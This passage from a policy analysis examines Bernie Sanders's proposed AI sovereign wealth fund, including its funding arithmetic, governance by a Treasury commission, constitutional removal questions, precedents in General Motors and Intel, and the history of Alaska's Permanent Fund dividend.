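Some people would lose more than they gained even with a payment of $1,029 a year. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) asks whether the levy would take from the ordinary Americans it is supposed to help, since their retirement accounts and pension funds own AI shares. Someone with $40,000 in AI shares would lose $20,000 when the levy halved their value. Five percent of that is $1,000 a year, about the same as the payment. The plan favours the many Americans who own few shares or none, as Sanders intends, but a middle-class worker close to retirement could easily have more than $40,000 in AI companies through an ordinary index fund.

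### What company dividends would bring in

The bill also states that no distribution "shall require the sale or other disposition" of the fund's shares. Axios reads this as a ban on selling and points out that the bill never explains how the fund would pay the 5 percent. The wording is weaker than a ban, but if the fund keeps its shares, nearly all of its cash has to come from company dividends.

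These dividends are small. Nvidia pays 25 cents a share each quarter, or a dollar a year. Its latest results imply about 24 billion shares, so it pays out roughly $24 billion a year, or 0.6 percent of a $4 trillion market value. If Nvidia paid the same total after the levy, the fund would receive half, which is about $12 billion, or $36 a person.

If every company in the fund paid a 0.6 percent dividend, the fund would collect $42 billion a year on $7 trillion, or $124 a person. Adding up the big companies' actual dividends gives a similar figure. At the end of 2025, Microsoft was paying 91 cents a share each quarter, Broadcom 65 cents, Meta 52.5 cents and Alphabet 21 cents. Together, those dividends came to about $55 billion a year. Half of that, plus half of Nvidia's dividends, is just under $40 billion, or $116 a person.

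Even this is probably too optimistic. Alphabet and Meta pay their dividends mostly out of advertising profits, and Microsoft relies heavily on office software. The bill would separate those businesses from AI, and much of the profit could therefore stay with companies the fund did not own. The new AI companies would own the data centres and have to pay for building more. OpenAI and Anthropic were not profitable when Sanders introduced the bill, and Avi-Yonah notes that AI companies do not typically pay dividends.

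Bolivia had the same problem in the 1990s, when it promised older citizens more than its company shares were earning.

### Finding the other $300 billion

The fund would hold half the votes, so it could press companies to pay larger dividends. Nvidia, at least, has the money. It earned $65 billion in its latest quarter, a rate of about $260 billion a year, and returned $28 billion to shareholders, mostly by buying back its own shares. If it returned that much every quarter, all as dividends, the fund would get $56 billion a year from Nvidia alone, or $165 a person.

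But a company dividend goes to every shareholder, so for each dollar the public received, private shareholders would receive another. To give the fund $350 billion, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year. Nvidia would have to pay $200 billion of that, about three-quarters of its profit. A company like OpenAI would have to raise the money from investors, which would trigger the matching rule and dilute the shareholders it was paying.

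The bill does not clearly direct the Commission to seek higher dividends either. None of its five goals is to raise cash for payments, and the closest is financial solvency. The fund's representatives on company boards have legal protection when they pursue those goals at shareholders' expense, but they might not have it if they demanded a dividend the company could not afford.

The bill forbids a payment that requires selling shares, but it does not expressly stop the Commission from choosing to sell them. If Congress votes for $350 billion and the fund has $42 billion in cash, however, the payment would appear to require a sale. A court might decide that Congress can spend only the cash on hand, or that the clause only protects the Commission from being ordered to sell. A later Congress could also remove the clause.

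Bearer-Friend and Polcz think the fund is large enough to sell shares regularly without losing influence. One way to do this indefinitely is to sell shares back to companies that are repurchasing their stock, in proportion to the fund's stake. Suppose a company has 200 shares, the fund owns 100, and the company buys back 20. If the fund sells 10 of those and private owners sell the other 10, the fund has 90 of the remaining 180, which is still half. This works only with companies that buy back a lot of stock, such as Nvidia.

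If the fund filled the gap by selling shares, it would have to sell about 4.4 percent of them each year, which would reduce a 50 percent stake to 32 percent in ten years. Avi-Yonah warns that eventually there may be no revenue left. That seems too pessimistic, because the fund would sell a percentage of its remaining shares each year. If share prices rose by 8 percent a year, the fund's dollar value would still grow by about 3 percent a year. But the fund would lose control over the companies, and Sanders told WHYY that half the representation at every major AI company is "the more important point".

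Bearer-Friend and Polcz also suggest borrowing against the shares or using derivatives, which are contracts based on the shares' price. For example, the fund could sell an investor the right to buy some of its shares later at a fixed price. The fund would get cash immediately but might have to hand over the shares, which the preservation clause seems designed to prevent. The bill gives the Commission no explicit power to borrow. If the Treasury borrowed the missing $308 billion every year at 4 percent interest, it would owe about $3.7 trillion after ten years, more than half of the fund's starting value.

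Congress could also make up the difference from general revenue, but taxpayers or lenders would then be providing most of the "AI dividend".

### If AI shares fell by 40 percent

A 40 percent fall would reduce the fund from $7 trillion to $4.2 trillion. The spending limit would drop almost as quickly because the bill averages the fund's value over only one year.

| | Average value of the fund | 5 percent draw | Per person |
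|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's estimate | $7.0tn | $350bn | $1,029 |
| Shares fall 40% halfway through the year | $5.6tn | $280bn | $824 |
| The following year, with no recovery | $4.2tn | $210bn | $618 |

With a five-year average, the payment after one full year at the lower price would still be about $947.

These are limits on spending. The fund's cash might not change much, because companies often keep paying the same dividend when their share price falls. If the fund never sold shares, it could have about $42 billion to spend both before and after the crash, well below the limit in either case. The fall would matter far more if the payments depended on selling shares.

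Nvidia has already fallen further than this. It was worth nearly $6 trillion in early October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026). By 20 November it was worth roughly $3 trillion. Investors had begun to doubt whether spending on data centres would pay off, and then Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a scandal. When the board brought him back on 23 November, the company gained nearly $1 trillion in a day. The fund's half of that gain would have been about $500 billion, more than the cost of one year's payments to the entire country.

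The bill's formula uses month-end prices, so it would have missed the lowest point. For October, it would have counted $4.93 trillion, the closing figure in The Straits Times' *Apple overtakes Nvidia to become world’s most valuable company* (2026).

Investors told AsiaOne that Huang's return did not settle the doubts about data centres (*Jensen Huang's stunning Nvidia return sparks relief for battered AI trade*, 2026). Baker, in *Just Say No to Bernie Sanders's AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, thinks the whole sector is probably a bubble. He compares Nvidia, whose value peaked at about 20 percent of American GDP, with Microsoft, which reached less than 6 percent in the bubble of the late 1990s. The comparison shows how much depends on one company, but not that its price is too high. At $4 trillion, Nvidia costs about 15 times its annual profit at the latest rate, which is not expensive if the profits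 last. They may not last, because they depend on other AI companies continuing to buy enormous numbers of chips.

Sanders says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses in a crash. "We're not going to lose any money," he told the Associated Press. He is right in a narrow sense, because the government would have paid nothing for the shares, shareholders do not usually owe a company's debts, and the bill bars the fund from bailing out failing AI companies. Avi-Yonah adds that the government could hold its shares after a fall and wait for prices to recover.

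When a company's share price drops, its shareholders lose money, not the company itself, and the fund would own half the shares. A 40 percent drop would make the public $2.8 trillion poorer. If the government needed to sell shares to make the payments, it could not wait for prices to recover. A family of four that had come to rely on $4,116 a year would receive $2,472, possibly in the middle of a recession.

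### What a 5 percent stake would pay

Sam Altman's offer of 5 percent of OpenAI came up in talks with the Trump administration, the Financial Times reported in July 2026. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) values the stake at $42.6 billion and describes the talks as early-stage. The talks could extend to other AI developers, and Congress might have to approve the plan.

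If every company in Sanders's estimate gave 5 percent of its shares, the fund would own $700 billion of stock instead of $7 trillion. A 5 percent draw would be $35 billion, or $103 a person. If only OpenAI gave shares, the draw would be about $6 a person. Company dividends would cover perhaps $12 of the $103.

A fund this small could sell shares more easily because it would have no controlling stake to protect. If it sold enough to pay the full $103, people would get nearly as much as Sanders's fund would pay without selling any shares.

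### Taxing profits instead

Some of Sanders's critics on the left question whether the government needs a fund. Nolan argues in *An AI-Funded Sovereign Wealth Fund Is Dangerous* that Congress can tax OpenAI, send people money, or do both, without owning any shares. The federal government issues its own currency, so the real limit on what it can pay out is inflation.

The fund would do little to limit inflation. If it sold shares to investors to fund the payments and households spent the money, demand would rise by about as much as if the Treasury had sold those investors bonds instead.

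A tax would also be a better way to raise cash from Nvidia. An additional 10 percent tax on its profits would raise about $26 billion a year, or $77 a person, if profits held up. Owning half the company would bring in $36 a person at the current dividend. The tax would not require separating businesses, valuing private shares or setting up a Commission.

An ordinary profits tax would not raise nearly enough for a $1,000 payment, however. Even Nvidia's entire annual profit, at the latest rate, is less than the $350 billion required. The $7 trillion valuation mostly reflects profits that investors expect AI companies to make in the future, and the tax cannot collect those until the companies earn them. A shareholder can raise cash from those expected profits now by selling shares to other investors. This is the best financial argument for ownership, but the preservation clause makes it much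 harder to use.

Owning shares would also let the government share in the gains of companies that grow enormously while reporting little taxable profit. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that technology billionaires keep their wealth in stock while the government collects taxes only in cash. If the government held the same shares as everyone else, a company could not report large gains to its shareholders and small ones to the tax authorities. Baker opposes the fund but accepts much of this argument. He would collect nonvoting shares as corporate tax from every company, not only those in AI. This would avoid giving the president power over AI companies, but the Treasury would still receive no cash from a company that paid its shareholders nothing.

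Nolan's larger worry is that people who receive payments from AI shares will start thinking like investors. They might oppose a safety rule or a limit on replacing workers because it could reduce their payments. A tax on AI profits carries some of the same risk, since the government would want those profits to continue, but voters would be less likely to follow Nvidia's share price. Nolan also concedes that paying people from a dedicated account can protect a programme. Americans believe they have earned their Social Security pensions because they paid into the system, and politicians find those pensions much harder to cut than other spending.

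## Who would control the shares

Sanders considers the votes that come with the shares more important than the payments. The bill gives those votes to the Independent Commission for Democratic AI, which would be within the Treasury Department. The Commission would also manage the fund and choose its representatives on company boards.

### How the commissioners would get the job

The president would appoint all seven commissioners with the Senate's approval, but only from lists supplied by the leaders of Congress. Under the Senate text, the Senate majority leader lists candidates for chair and for three seats reserved for a labour representative, an AI expert and a representative of public safety or national security. The Speaker of the House lists candidates for vice-chair and for two seats reserved for a privacy expert and someone who has managed a pension fund or similar institution.

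No more than four commissioners may belong to the same party, but this gives the minority party limited protection. Minority leaders supply no lists of candidates, and the majority leader and Speaker only have to consult the minority's senior committee members about five of the seats. The majority leader and Speaker could also fill the other three places with sympathetic people who belong to no party. The bill sets no minimum length for a list, so a leader could send the president a single name.

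Commissioners would serve five-year terms. The bill does not stagger these terms, so all seven would end at about the same time, and one president could replace the whole Commission at once.

The conflict-of-interest rules bar commissioners, their spouses and their dependants from owning any part of a covered AI company or sitting on its board. Nobody who worked for one in the previous two years can become a commissioner, and former commissioners must wait five years before taking a job at one. The Commission must publish its votes at least every quarter and report once a year on its main positions in company boardrooms. The annual report must cover "each commissioner serving on the board" of an AI company, although another clause bars commissioners from those boards. The drafters probably meant the fund's representatives.

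Only one of the seven commissioners must have experience managing money. The bill also sets commissioners' pay by the day, which suggests a part-time job, and that seems insufficient for overseeing a $7 trillion fund.

### Five goals and no duty to seek the best return

The Commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Alaska's trustees and Norway's managers invest mainly for returns, but the Commission would have no duty to do so. Solvency is a much weaker requirement, since a company can pay its debts for decades while earning very little. The bill also doesn't specify whether this means the fund's solvency or the companies'.

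The bill also does not rank the goals. Suppose a company wants to build a gas-powered data centre that would employ 3,000 construction workers. The Commission could vote for it because of worker welfare or against it because of sustainability, and either vote would comply with the law. The Commission has to consult the Secretary of Labor about managing the fund, but it does not have to consult any official responsible for the other goals.

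The fund's representatives on company boards would have to pursue the same five goals. Normally, directors must act in the interests of the company and its shareholders, who can sue them if they don't. The bill would make the five goals a proper purpose for the fund's representatives, even if pursuing them costs the company or its private shareholders money. It would override company charters and state law, including the rules for public benefit corporations such as Anthropic, whose directors already have to balance profit against a public purpose.

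If a board delayed a profitable model for six months of safety testing, at a cost of $2 billion, shareholders could not sue the fund's representatives for putting safety first. The bill also protects the board's decision itself. *An End to AI Competition?*, from the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, interprets this as shielding the other directors who agreed. The public would bear half the cost through the fund, and private shareholders would bear the other half without having chosen the goals.

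### What half the votes would allow

In the op-ed quoted by Schneier on Security, Sanders wrote that the government's shares and "equal representation" on each board would let it block harmful decisions and push for helpful ones. Half the votes would give it more power than he described at some companies and less at others.

The company from earlier has 200 shares after the levy, and the fund holds 100 of them. Shareholders vote on a few large questions, mainly who sits on the board and whether to sell or merge the company. If a merger needs more than half of all the votes, the fund can block it alone but needs other shareholders' votes to approve it, because it holds only half.

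Board elections usually depend on the votes cast, and many small shareholders never vote. If the fund votes its 100 shares and private owners vote 80, the fund has 56 percent of the votes. It could then choose every director, even if all the private owners who voted opposed it, unless the company's rules reserved seats for them. The bill directs the Commission to elect representatives "in the largest number" its shares allow. At a typical listed company, that could mean the whole board, whereas Sanders described half.

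In a private company with a few large owners, all of them are likely to vote. If they unite against the fund, the vote is tied at 100 to 100, and the bill has no rule for breaking the deadlock. Existing directors normally stay until someone replaces them, so that would favour whoever already ran the company.

Suppose the two sides compromise on a board of ten, with five directors from the fund. Because a tied motion fails, the fund's directors can stop anything that needs the board's approval, such as a merger or the budget for a new data centre. They cannot make the company adopt a safety test or dismiss its chief executive if the other five object. They also cannot stop managers from releasing a dangerous model if the managers don't need the board's permission. They would first have to win a sixth vote for a rule requiring that permission.

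The government could get a veto without owning half the stock by taking a "golden share," which lets its holder block particular decisions regardless of the size of its stake. The Trump administration took one in U.S. Steel as a condition of the company's merger with Nippon Steel. Congress could design one that covered the release of dangerous models. This would do more for safety than five of ten board seats and would not dilute existing shareholders, but it would raise no money.

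### Whether the president could fire the commissioners

The bill lets the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." Eleven days after Sanders introduced it, the Supreme Court struck down a clause with the same wording.

In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because he considered their service inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not accuse them of misconduct. A 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners from being fired this way. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices overruled that precedent. They reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to fire the officials who exercise it for him.

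The ruling applies to the Commission only if voting shares counts as executive power. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists three powers that the Court treated as executive: issuing binding rules, judging cases inside the agency and suing in federal court. The bill gives the Commission none of these, and the Commission's lawyers could argue that it merely acts as a shareholder. But the Court also said that an agency uses executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. A court would probably decide that the Commission does this, because it would sit inside the Treasury and use shares collected as a tax to pursue goals set by Congress, at other shareholders' expense if necessary.

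The early history doesn't help the Commission much either. Slaughter's side cited the Sinking Fund Commission, which Congress created in 1790 to buy back government debt. It is perhaps the closest early parallel to a federal investment board. The Court answered that the president could remove all of the Sinking Fund Commission's members from that work, even the vice president and the chief justice.

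The Federal Reserve kept its protection in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Court relied on a tradition of keeping monetary policy out of politics that goes back to the country's first national banks. The Commission would have no role in monetary policy.

If the Commission lost its protection, the president could fire a commissioner for voting against his wishes. He would need the lists and the Senate to appoint a replacement, but he might choose to leave the seat empty. The bill doesn't set a minimum number of commissioners who must take part in a decision, so if he fired four, the remaining three might be able to vote half the stock of the AI industry.

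Congress could add a quorum or require more than a simple majority, two options that the Congressional Research Service suggests for commissions in general. If the Commission needed five votes to act, a party with four seats would have to persuade another member. But a president could then keep the shares from being voted by firing enough commissioners, which would leave the private owners to choose each company's board.

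The lists might also be unconstitutional. The Court wrote that Congress may not "saddle" the president with officials he cannot work with, though the case did not involve lists. The ruling also affects the break-ups the bill requires, because the FTC would enforce them and its members now answer to the president.

### Regulating companies the government partly owns

The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders expect public ownership to make the government more lenient with AI companies. If Nvidia grew from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, they write on Schneier on Security, the value of the fund's stake would double, so its managers would support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. Schneier and Sanders suspect that AI billionaires are open to the idea because they expect favourable policies to be worth more to them than what they give up.

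The bill partly deals with this conflict of interest. Commissioners could not own AI shares, would have no duty to make the fund grow and would not write AI regulations. Congress would have a bigger conflict, since it passes the laws and spends the money. If a safety law reduced the value of AI companies by 10 percent, the fund would lose $700 billion and the annual spending limit would fall by $35 billion, or $103 a person. Voters would probably complain. The conflict would be milder if the payments came only from company dividends, which do not automatically fall with share prices.

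The fund would also own half of each large company and no shares in start-ups below the $200 million threshold. A rule that OpenAI could easily follow but that would ruin a small competitor could therefore make the fund richer. The American Action Forum warns that companies could use the government's board seats to lobby for such rules.

Schneier and his co-author offer weaker historical evidence. They argue that Norway's dependence on oil companies has held back its climate policy. But Norway depends on oil mainly because it produces and taxes so much of it, and that would remain true if its fund sold every oil share. They would rather tax data centres' energy use and pay for publicly run AI models. The tax has a similar problem, because the government would earn more when data centres used more electricity. Public models would avoid this problem, but Schneier and his co-author concede that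 Apertus, the Swiss model they admire, does not seriously compete with the leading models.

### One owner in every rival company

Suppose OpenAI cuts its prices and gains $1 billion in profit, while Anthropic loses $1.5 billion. An investor who owns only OpenAI shares benefits, but one who owns half of both companies loses $250 million and would have preferred no price cut. Economists call this the problem of common ownership. The Washington Examiner's *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab* predicts that companies with the same government owner would largely act together.

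The American Action Forum makes the same objection but overstates it by describing common ownership as generally illegal. Ordinary index funds own shares in most of the big rivals. The law it cites, Section 8 of the Clayton Act, bars one person from serving as a director of two competing companies. The Commission could comply by putting different people on the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic, but they would still have the same employer and the same five goals.

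The fund would have less reason than a private investor to want high prices, since its goals include fair competition but not profit. The bill also forbids the Commission from using its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates how they compete, or has that effect. The American Action Forum asks how anyone would enforce this when every representative has the same instructions. The bill doesn't specify who would enforce the ban or what the penalty would be for breaking it.

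The ban could also hinder the fund's most useful work. For example, the Commission might want every AI company to test new models for 90 days before release. A company that did this alone would lose customers to its rivals, so there is a good case for requiring it of all of them. But the Commission would then be coordinating release dates, which are an important part of how AI companies compete. A strict reading of the ban would prevent the 90-day rule, while a loose reading might also allow coordination that hurts customers. Congress could avoid the problem by passing the testing rule as an ordinary law, which wouldn't require owning any shares.

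### New aims after an election

The five goals are broad enough for different administrations to use them in very different ways without changing the law. One could rely on worker welfare to make AI companies recognise unions, and the next could rely on public safety to make them sell models to the armed forces on the government's terms.

The American Action Forum expects the effects to spread beyond the votes. Suppliers might worry more about their relationship with the White House than about their products, and independent directors might change their positions for fear of retaliation. Sweden's wage-earner funds, which had strong union representation on their boards, raised similar fears about politics in the boardroom. Norway limits the risk by capping its fund at 10 percent of the votes in any company.

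Sanders responds that a handful of billionaires already make these decisions in private, whereas the Commission would publish its votes. That is an advantage, but directors also influence companies in ways other than voting. The annual report on the fund's boardroom activity must omit confidential information that could affect a company's share price, so it might never mention a threat to block a merger. The Senate and the party limit would provide some protection against abuse, but after *Slaughter*, much of that protection would depend on presidents choosing not to fire commissioners who disagreed with them.

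### General Motors and Intel

DeHaven thinks Republican criticism of Sanders will be unconvincing because Trump set a precedent for the idea. The federal government had also owned parts of large companies before Trump. It accepted limits on how it could vote its shares in General Motors and later in Intel. The Sanders bill does not contain those limits.

| | General Motors | Intel | AI fund |
|---|---|---|---|
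| Government's stake | 60.8% in 2009 | 9.9% in 2025 | 50% |
| What it gave | $49.5bn in aid | $8.9bn in grants already awarded | Nothing |
| How it votes | Only on core matters, such as choosing the board | With Intel's board, with limited exceptions | On everything, to promote five goals |
| Result | $10.5bn loss by December 2013 | Worth about $25bn in November 2026 | – |

The Treasury received 60.8 percent of General Motors when the company came out of bankruptcy in July 2009, enough to run it. But the Treasury planned to stay out of daily management, maximise its return and sell as soon as practicable, according to *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2009), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors. The GAO added a month later that the Treasury would vote only on core questions such as who sat on the board. A trust for retired workers' health care received 17.5 percent of the company and could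 pick one director but could not vote its shares, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Obama Administration Auto Restructuring Initiative General Motors Restructuring*.

The Treasury still attached conditions to its money. General Motors had to limit executive pay and try to keep its American production at or above 90 percent of the level in its business plan. The GAO thought these conditions showed how hard it would be for the Treasury to balance its roles.

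The government had its greatest influence earlier, as a lender. President Obama rejected General Motors' first restructuring plan and demanded a more aggressive one. Between the end of 2008 and its reorganisation, the company cut its American factories from 47 to 34 and its hourly workforce by 12 percent. A Commission responsible for worker welfare might have struggled to vote for those cuts, even if the alternative was the company collapsing and everyone losing their jobs.

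The Treasury sold almost half its General Motors shares for $13.5 billion in November 2010, according to the GAO. In December 2012 the company bought back another 200 million at $27.50 each, slightly above the market price. That left the government with 22 percent of the company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of TARP Assistance* (2013). The Treasury sold its last shares a year later, having recovered $39 billion, according to Automotive Fleet's *Feds Sell Last Shares of GM Stock* (2013). The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of TARP Assistance in the Restructuring of General Motors* (2014) puts the final shortfall at $10.5 billion. The loss is weak evidence about the hands-off approach, because the Treasury was rescuing a failing company and wanted to sell quickly.

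Intel was struggling but not bankrupt when it announced on 22 August 2025 that the government would buy 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, using grants the company had already won. The government got no board seat and no special access to information. Its shares carry votes, but it agreed to vote with Intel's board in most cases. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said that the shares would carry no votes, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025).

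This arrangement makes Intel's directors harder to remove. If everyone votes, shareholders who want to outvote them now need about 55.5 percent of the 90.1 percent of shares that the government doesn't hold. Intel warned in a filing that the government's stake "reduces the voting and other governance rights" of its stockholders, according to TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal*.

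The limits on voting also did not restrict the other ways the government could pressure Intel. Earlier that August, before the government owned any shares, Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. According to documents from a shareholder's lawsuit, described in TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026), a government lawyer then warned Intel that refusing the deal "will have consequences". The board called the terms unattractive in its minutes but approved them within days. Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. A president who can withhold grants already has power over a company, and controlling half the votes as well would give him a good deal more.

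The deal has made money so far on paper. The stake was worth about $61 billion when Intel's shares reached a record on 22 June 2026, according to *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026). Ten days later Trump said, "I think we made 60 or $70 billion," but even at the record price the gain was about $52 billion. By 27 November the stake had fallen to about $25 billion, still nearly three times what the government gave for it. Intel suspended its dividend in 2024, so the government can't cash in any of the gain without selling shares.

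## Alaska: how an oil fund came to pay every resident

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly Permanent Fund dividend, or PFD, since 1982. For most of that time, politicians let a formula set the amount. Since 2016 they have set it in the annual budget, where it competes for money with schools, ferries and prisons. Alaskans use "full dividend" to mean the amount the old formula would give, which the state has not paid for years.

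### Saving part of the oil money

In 1967 companies discovered a huge oil field at Prudhoe Bay, on land the state owned. Alaska had been a state for less than a decade, and its budget in 1969 was $124 million. In the 1981 fiscal year it collected $3.7 billion from oil, according to the U.S. Supreme Court, which later ruled on who could share in the money.

In 1969, oil companies paid Alaska $900 million for drilling leases. The state spent the money within a few years, and many Alaskans felt they had gained little from it. As the pipeline from Prudhoe Bay neared completion, Governor Jay Hammond and the legislature wanted to prevent their successors from spending some of the oil revenue it would bring. An ordinary law could not do this, because Alaska's constitution bars the state from reserving tax and licence income for a special purpose.

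Voters therefore amended the state constitution in 1976 to create the Permanent Fund. The amendment requires the state to deposit at least 25 percent of its mineral royalties and similar payments for the use of its land. These deposits form the principal, which the state may invest but not spend. The rule does not cover taxes on oil companies, so most oil revenue still went into the budget.

The fund received its first deposit in 1977. Legislators also added money voluntarily while oil prices were high. In fiscal year 1981, about $400 million of oil revenue went straight into the fund, and the legislature added another $900 million.

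The fund began with bonds only, but the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (APFC), the state-owned company that manages it, now invests much more widely. Based on figures in APFC's *Committed to Alaskans* (2026), about 35 percent is in listed shares, 20 percent in bonds, 16 percent in private companies and 9 percent in property, with most of the rest in infrastructure, private lending and hedge-fund-style strategies.

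The Permanent Fund has long received more money from investment returns than from oil, and it could continue if Alaska's oil ran out. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation reported in February 2026 that the fund had earned $114.5 billion since 1977, of which the state had distributed $51.4 billion and kept $63.1 billion invested. The fund was then worth $86.3 billion, so deposits accounted for only about $23 billion of it. In the 2026 fiscal year, royalties added $535 million and the state withdrew $3.8 billion.

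### Why Hammond wanted everyone to get a cheque

Hammond, a Republican who had been a bush pilot and hunting guide, thought the oil belonged to Alaskans in common and that they would often spend its proceeds more sensibly than legislators. He also saw the dividend as a way to protect the fund's earnings, since the constitution protected only the principal. He reasoned that if every household received a cheque from the earnings each autumn, voters would notice as soon as politicians tried to spend the money on something else.

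His original plan favored long-term residents. Under a 1980 law, each adult would receive $50 for every year of residence since Alaska became a state in 1959. Someone who had lived there the whole time would get $1,050 in the first year, and a recent arrival would get $50. The Alaska Supreme Court upheld the law in *Williams v. Zobel*, but Dimond dissented, objecting that the only difference between the two people was twenty years of residence.

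Ronald and Patricia Zobel, who had moved to Alaska in 1978, took the case to the U.S. Supreme Court. In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), the Court ruled that the plan violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The state had argued that the payments would encourage people to stay, give them a reason to want the fund managed well, and reward long-time residents for their contributions. The Court rejected the first two arguments because a payment in 1980 could not affect where someone had lived in 1965. It rejected the third as an illegitimate aim, since a state that could ration oil money by length of residence might ration schools or other services in the same way.

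The legislature had already prepared a replacement that paid every eligible resident, including children, the same amount. The first payment was $1,000. Outsiders admire the equal shares more than any other feature of Alaska's system, but those shares resulted from the Zobels' lawsuit, not Hammond's design.

Alaska also abolished its income tax in 1980, a decision that matters just as much to the payment's politics. Hammond disliked the idea but did not veto it, which he later said he regretted, according to Lund in *Alaska gubernatorial candidates*. The state has no general sales tax either. When oil revenue falls, the legislature must therefore cut services, spend savings, introduce a tax that most residents have never paid or reduce the payment.

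For more than thirty years Alaska left the payment alone, much as Hammond had hoped. In a 1999 advisory vote, about 83 percent of voters opposed using the fund's earnings to pay for government.

### How the formula works

The formula adds up the fund's net income over the last five fiscal years, takes 21 percent of the total and assigns half of that to payments. Net income here includes profits on assets the fund has sold, but not paper gains on those it still holds.

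Suppose the fund's net income in five successive years is $3 billion, $4 billion, $5 billion, $6 billion and $2 billion.

1. The total is $20 billion.
2. Twenty-one percent of that is $4.2 billion.
3. Half of $4.2 billion is $2.1 billion.
4. Divided among 620,000 people, roughly the number Alaska paid in 2025, that is $3,387 each.

Twenty-one percent of a five-year total is slightly more than one average year's income. Residents therefore get about half of what the fund earns in a typical year.

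The five-year total is supposed to keep the payment steady, but it doesn't do this very well. If the managers sell a lot of shares the next year and net income is $8 billion, that year replaces the $3 billion year in the total. The total rises to $25 billion and each person gets $4,234, an increase of nearly $850. The fund may not have grown at all that year, because the managers could have turned old paper gains into cash.

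Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, Alaska's newly elected governor, makes this criticism in Alaska Public Media's *Why Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins thinks he can win the Alaska governor's race* (2026). He says the formula dates from the early 1980s and suited a fund invested mostly in bonds, but income from shares and private companies varies far too much for it.

### The 2016 veto

Oil sold for more than $100 a barrel in mid-2014 and less than $30 in early 2016. Alaska's budget depended on oil revenue, and the state was soon spending billions of dollars more each year than it collected.

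Bill Walker, an independent who became governor in 2014, wanted to use some of the fund's earnings to pay for services. The Senate passed a bill to do this and reduce the payment, but the House did not. Walker complained that the House had failed to show "leadership and momentum and statesmanship", according to the Peninsula Clarion's *With budget at stake, governor contemplates veto of PFD checks*. He then used his power to reduce budget items to cut the 2016 payment from more than $2,000 to $1,022, the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto* reports.

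Walker told the Associated Press (2017) that the veto was "by far" his hardest decision as governor, but that without it there might be no future payments. The cut ended the assumption that nobody could reduce the payment, but it did not pay for any services that year because the vetoed money stayed in the fund.

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. They had a reasonable argument, because the law says the fund's managers "shall transfer" the formula amount each year, which sounds like an order. They also argued that the 1976 amendment had freed the fund from the constitution's ban on reserving revenue for a special purpose.

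In *Wielechowski v. State* (2017), the Alaska Supreme Court disagreed. The constitution forbids reserving public money for a special purpose, and the court held that the amendment exempted only the royalties going into the fund, not the income coming out. A law that automatically sent part of that income to residents every year would therefore be unconstitutional. The payment needs an appropriation like any other spending, and the governor can veto it.

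Megan Wallace, the legislature's chief counsel, later explained that legislators may appropriate "any amount" of the fund's available earnings each year "for any public purpose", regardless of the formula. They can pay residents more than the formula amount, less, or nothing. Alaskans had received dividends for 34 years before this became an issue. Under the Sanders bill, the payment would depend on a yearly vote from the start, as Alaska's does now.

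### Opening the fund to the state budget

In 2018 the legislature passed a law introducing the percent-of-market-value draw, as Walker had asked. The state can spend the draw on services as well as payments. The rate was 5.25 percent for the first three years and has been 5 percent since.

The average covers the first five of the previous six fiscal years. For the year that began in July 2026, the state uses the fund's values from June 2021 to June 2025 and leaves out June 2026. The resulting draw was $4.0 billion, which implies an average value of about $80 billion.

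The legislature did not decide how to divide the draw, and it left the old payment formula in place. In 2026, payments under the formula would have taken about $2.4 billion, or 59 percent of the draw, leaving $1.6 billion for everything else. The legislature instead spent 17 percent of the draw on the main payment.

By May 2026 the Permanent Fund was providing about 66 percent of the state's general fund, according to APFC (2026). In 1981 oil had provided 89 percent of the state's revenue. Alaska has replaced much of its oil income with investment income, but it now relies on that income so heavily that raising the payment to residents reduces the money for services almost dollar for dollar.

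### The promise of a full dividend

Mike Dunleavy, a Republican, won the 2018 election for governor after promising full dividends and back pay for the earlier cuts. The Juneau Empire's *Begich, Dunleavy stand at dividend divide in final debate* put the cost at $6 billion. Dunleavy's Democratic opponent, Mark Begich, promised a payment the state could sustain.

Dunleavy then tried to fund the full payment by cutting services. In June 2019 he refused to support a Senate bill for a $1,600 payment, saying it "kills the Permanent Fund Dividend as we know it", and held a rally in his home town of Wasilla to demand the full amount. At the end of that month he vetoed more than $400 million of spending, including $130 million for the University of Alaska. His opponents began collecting signatures to remove him from office. He reversed some of the cuts within weeks, and Alaskans got about $1,600 that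 year, roughly what the Senate bill had proposed. The recall campaign ended in 2021 without enough signatures to force a vote.

Recent payments have depended more on oil prices and bargaining than on how well the fund has done:

| Year | Payment per person | Energy relief included |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $3,284 | $662 |
| 2023 | $1,312 | – |
| 2024 | $1,702 | $298 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | – |
| 2026 | $1,200 | $200 |

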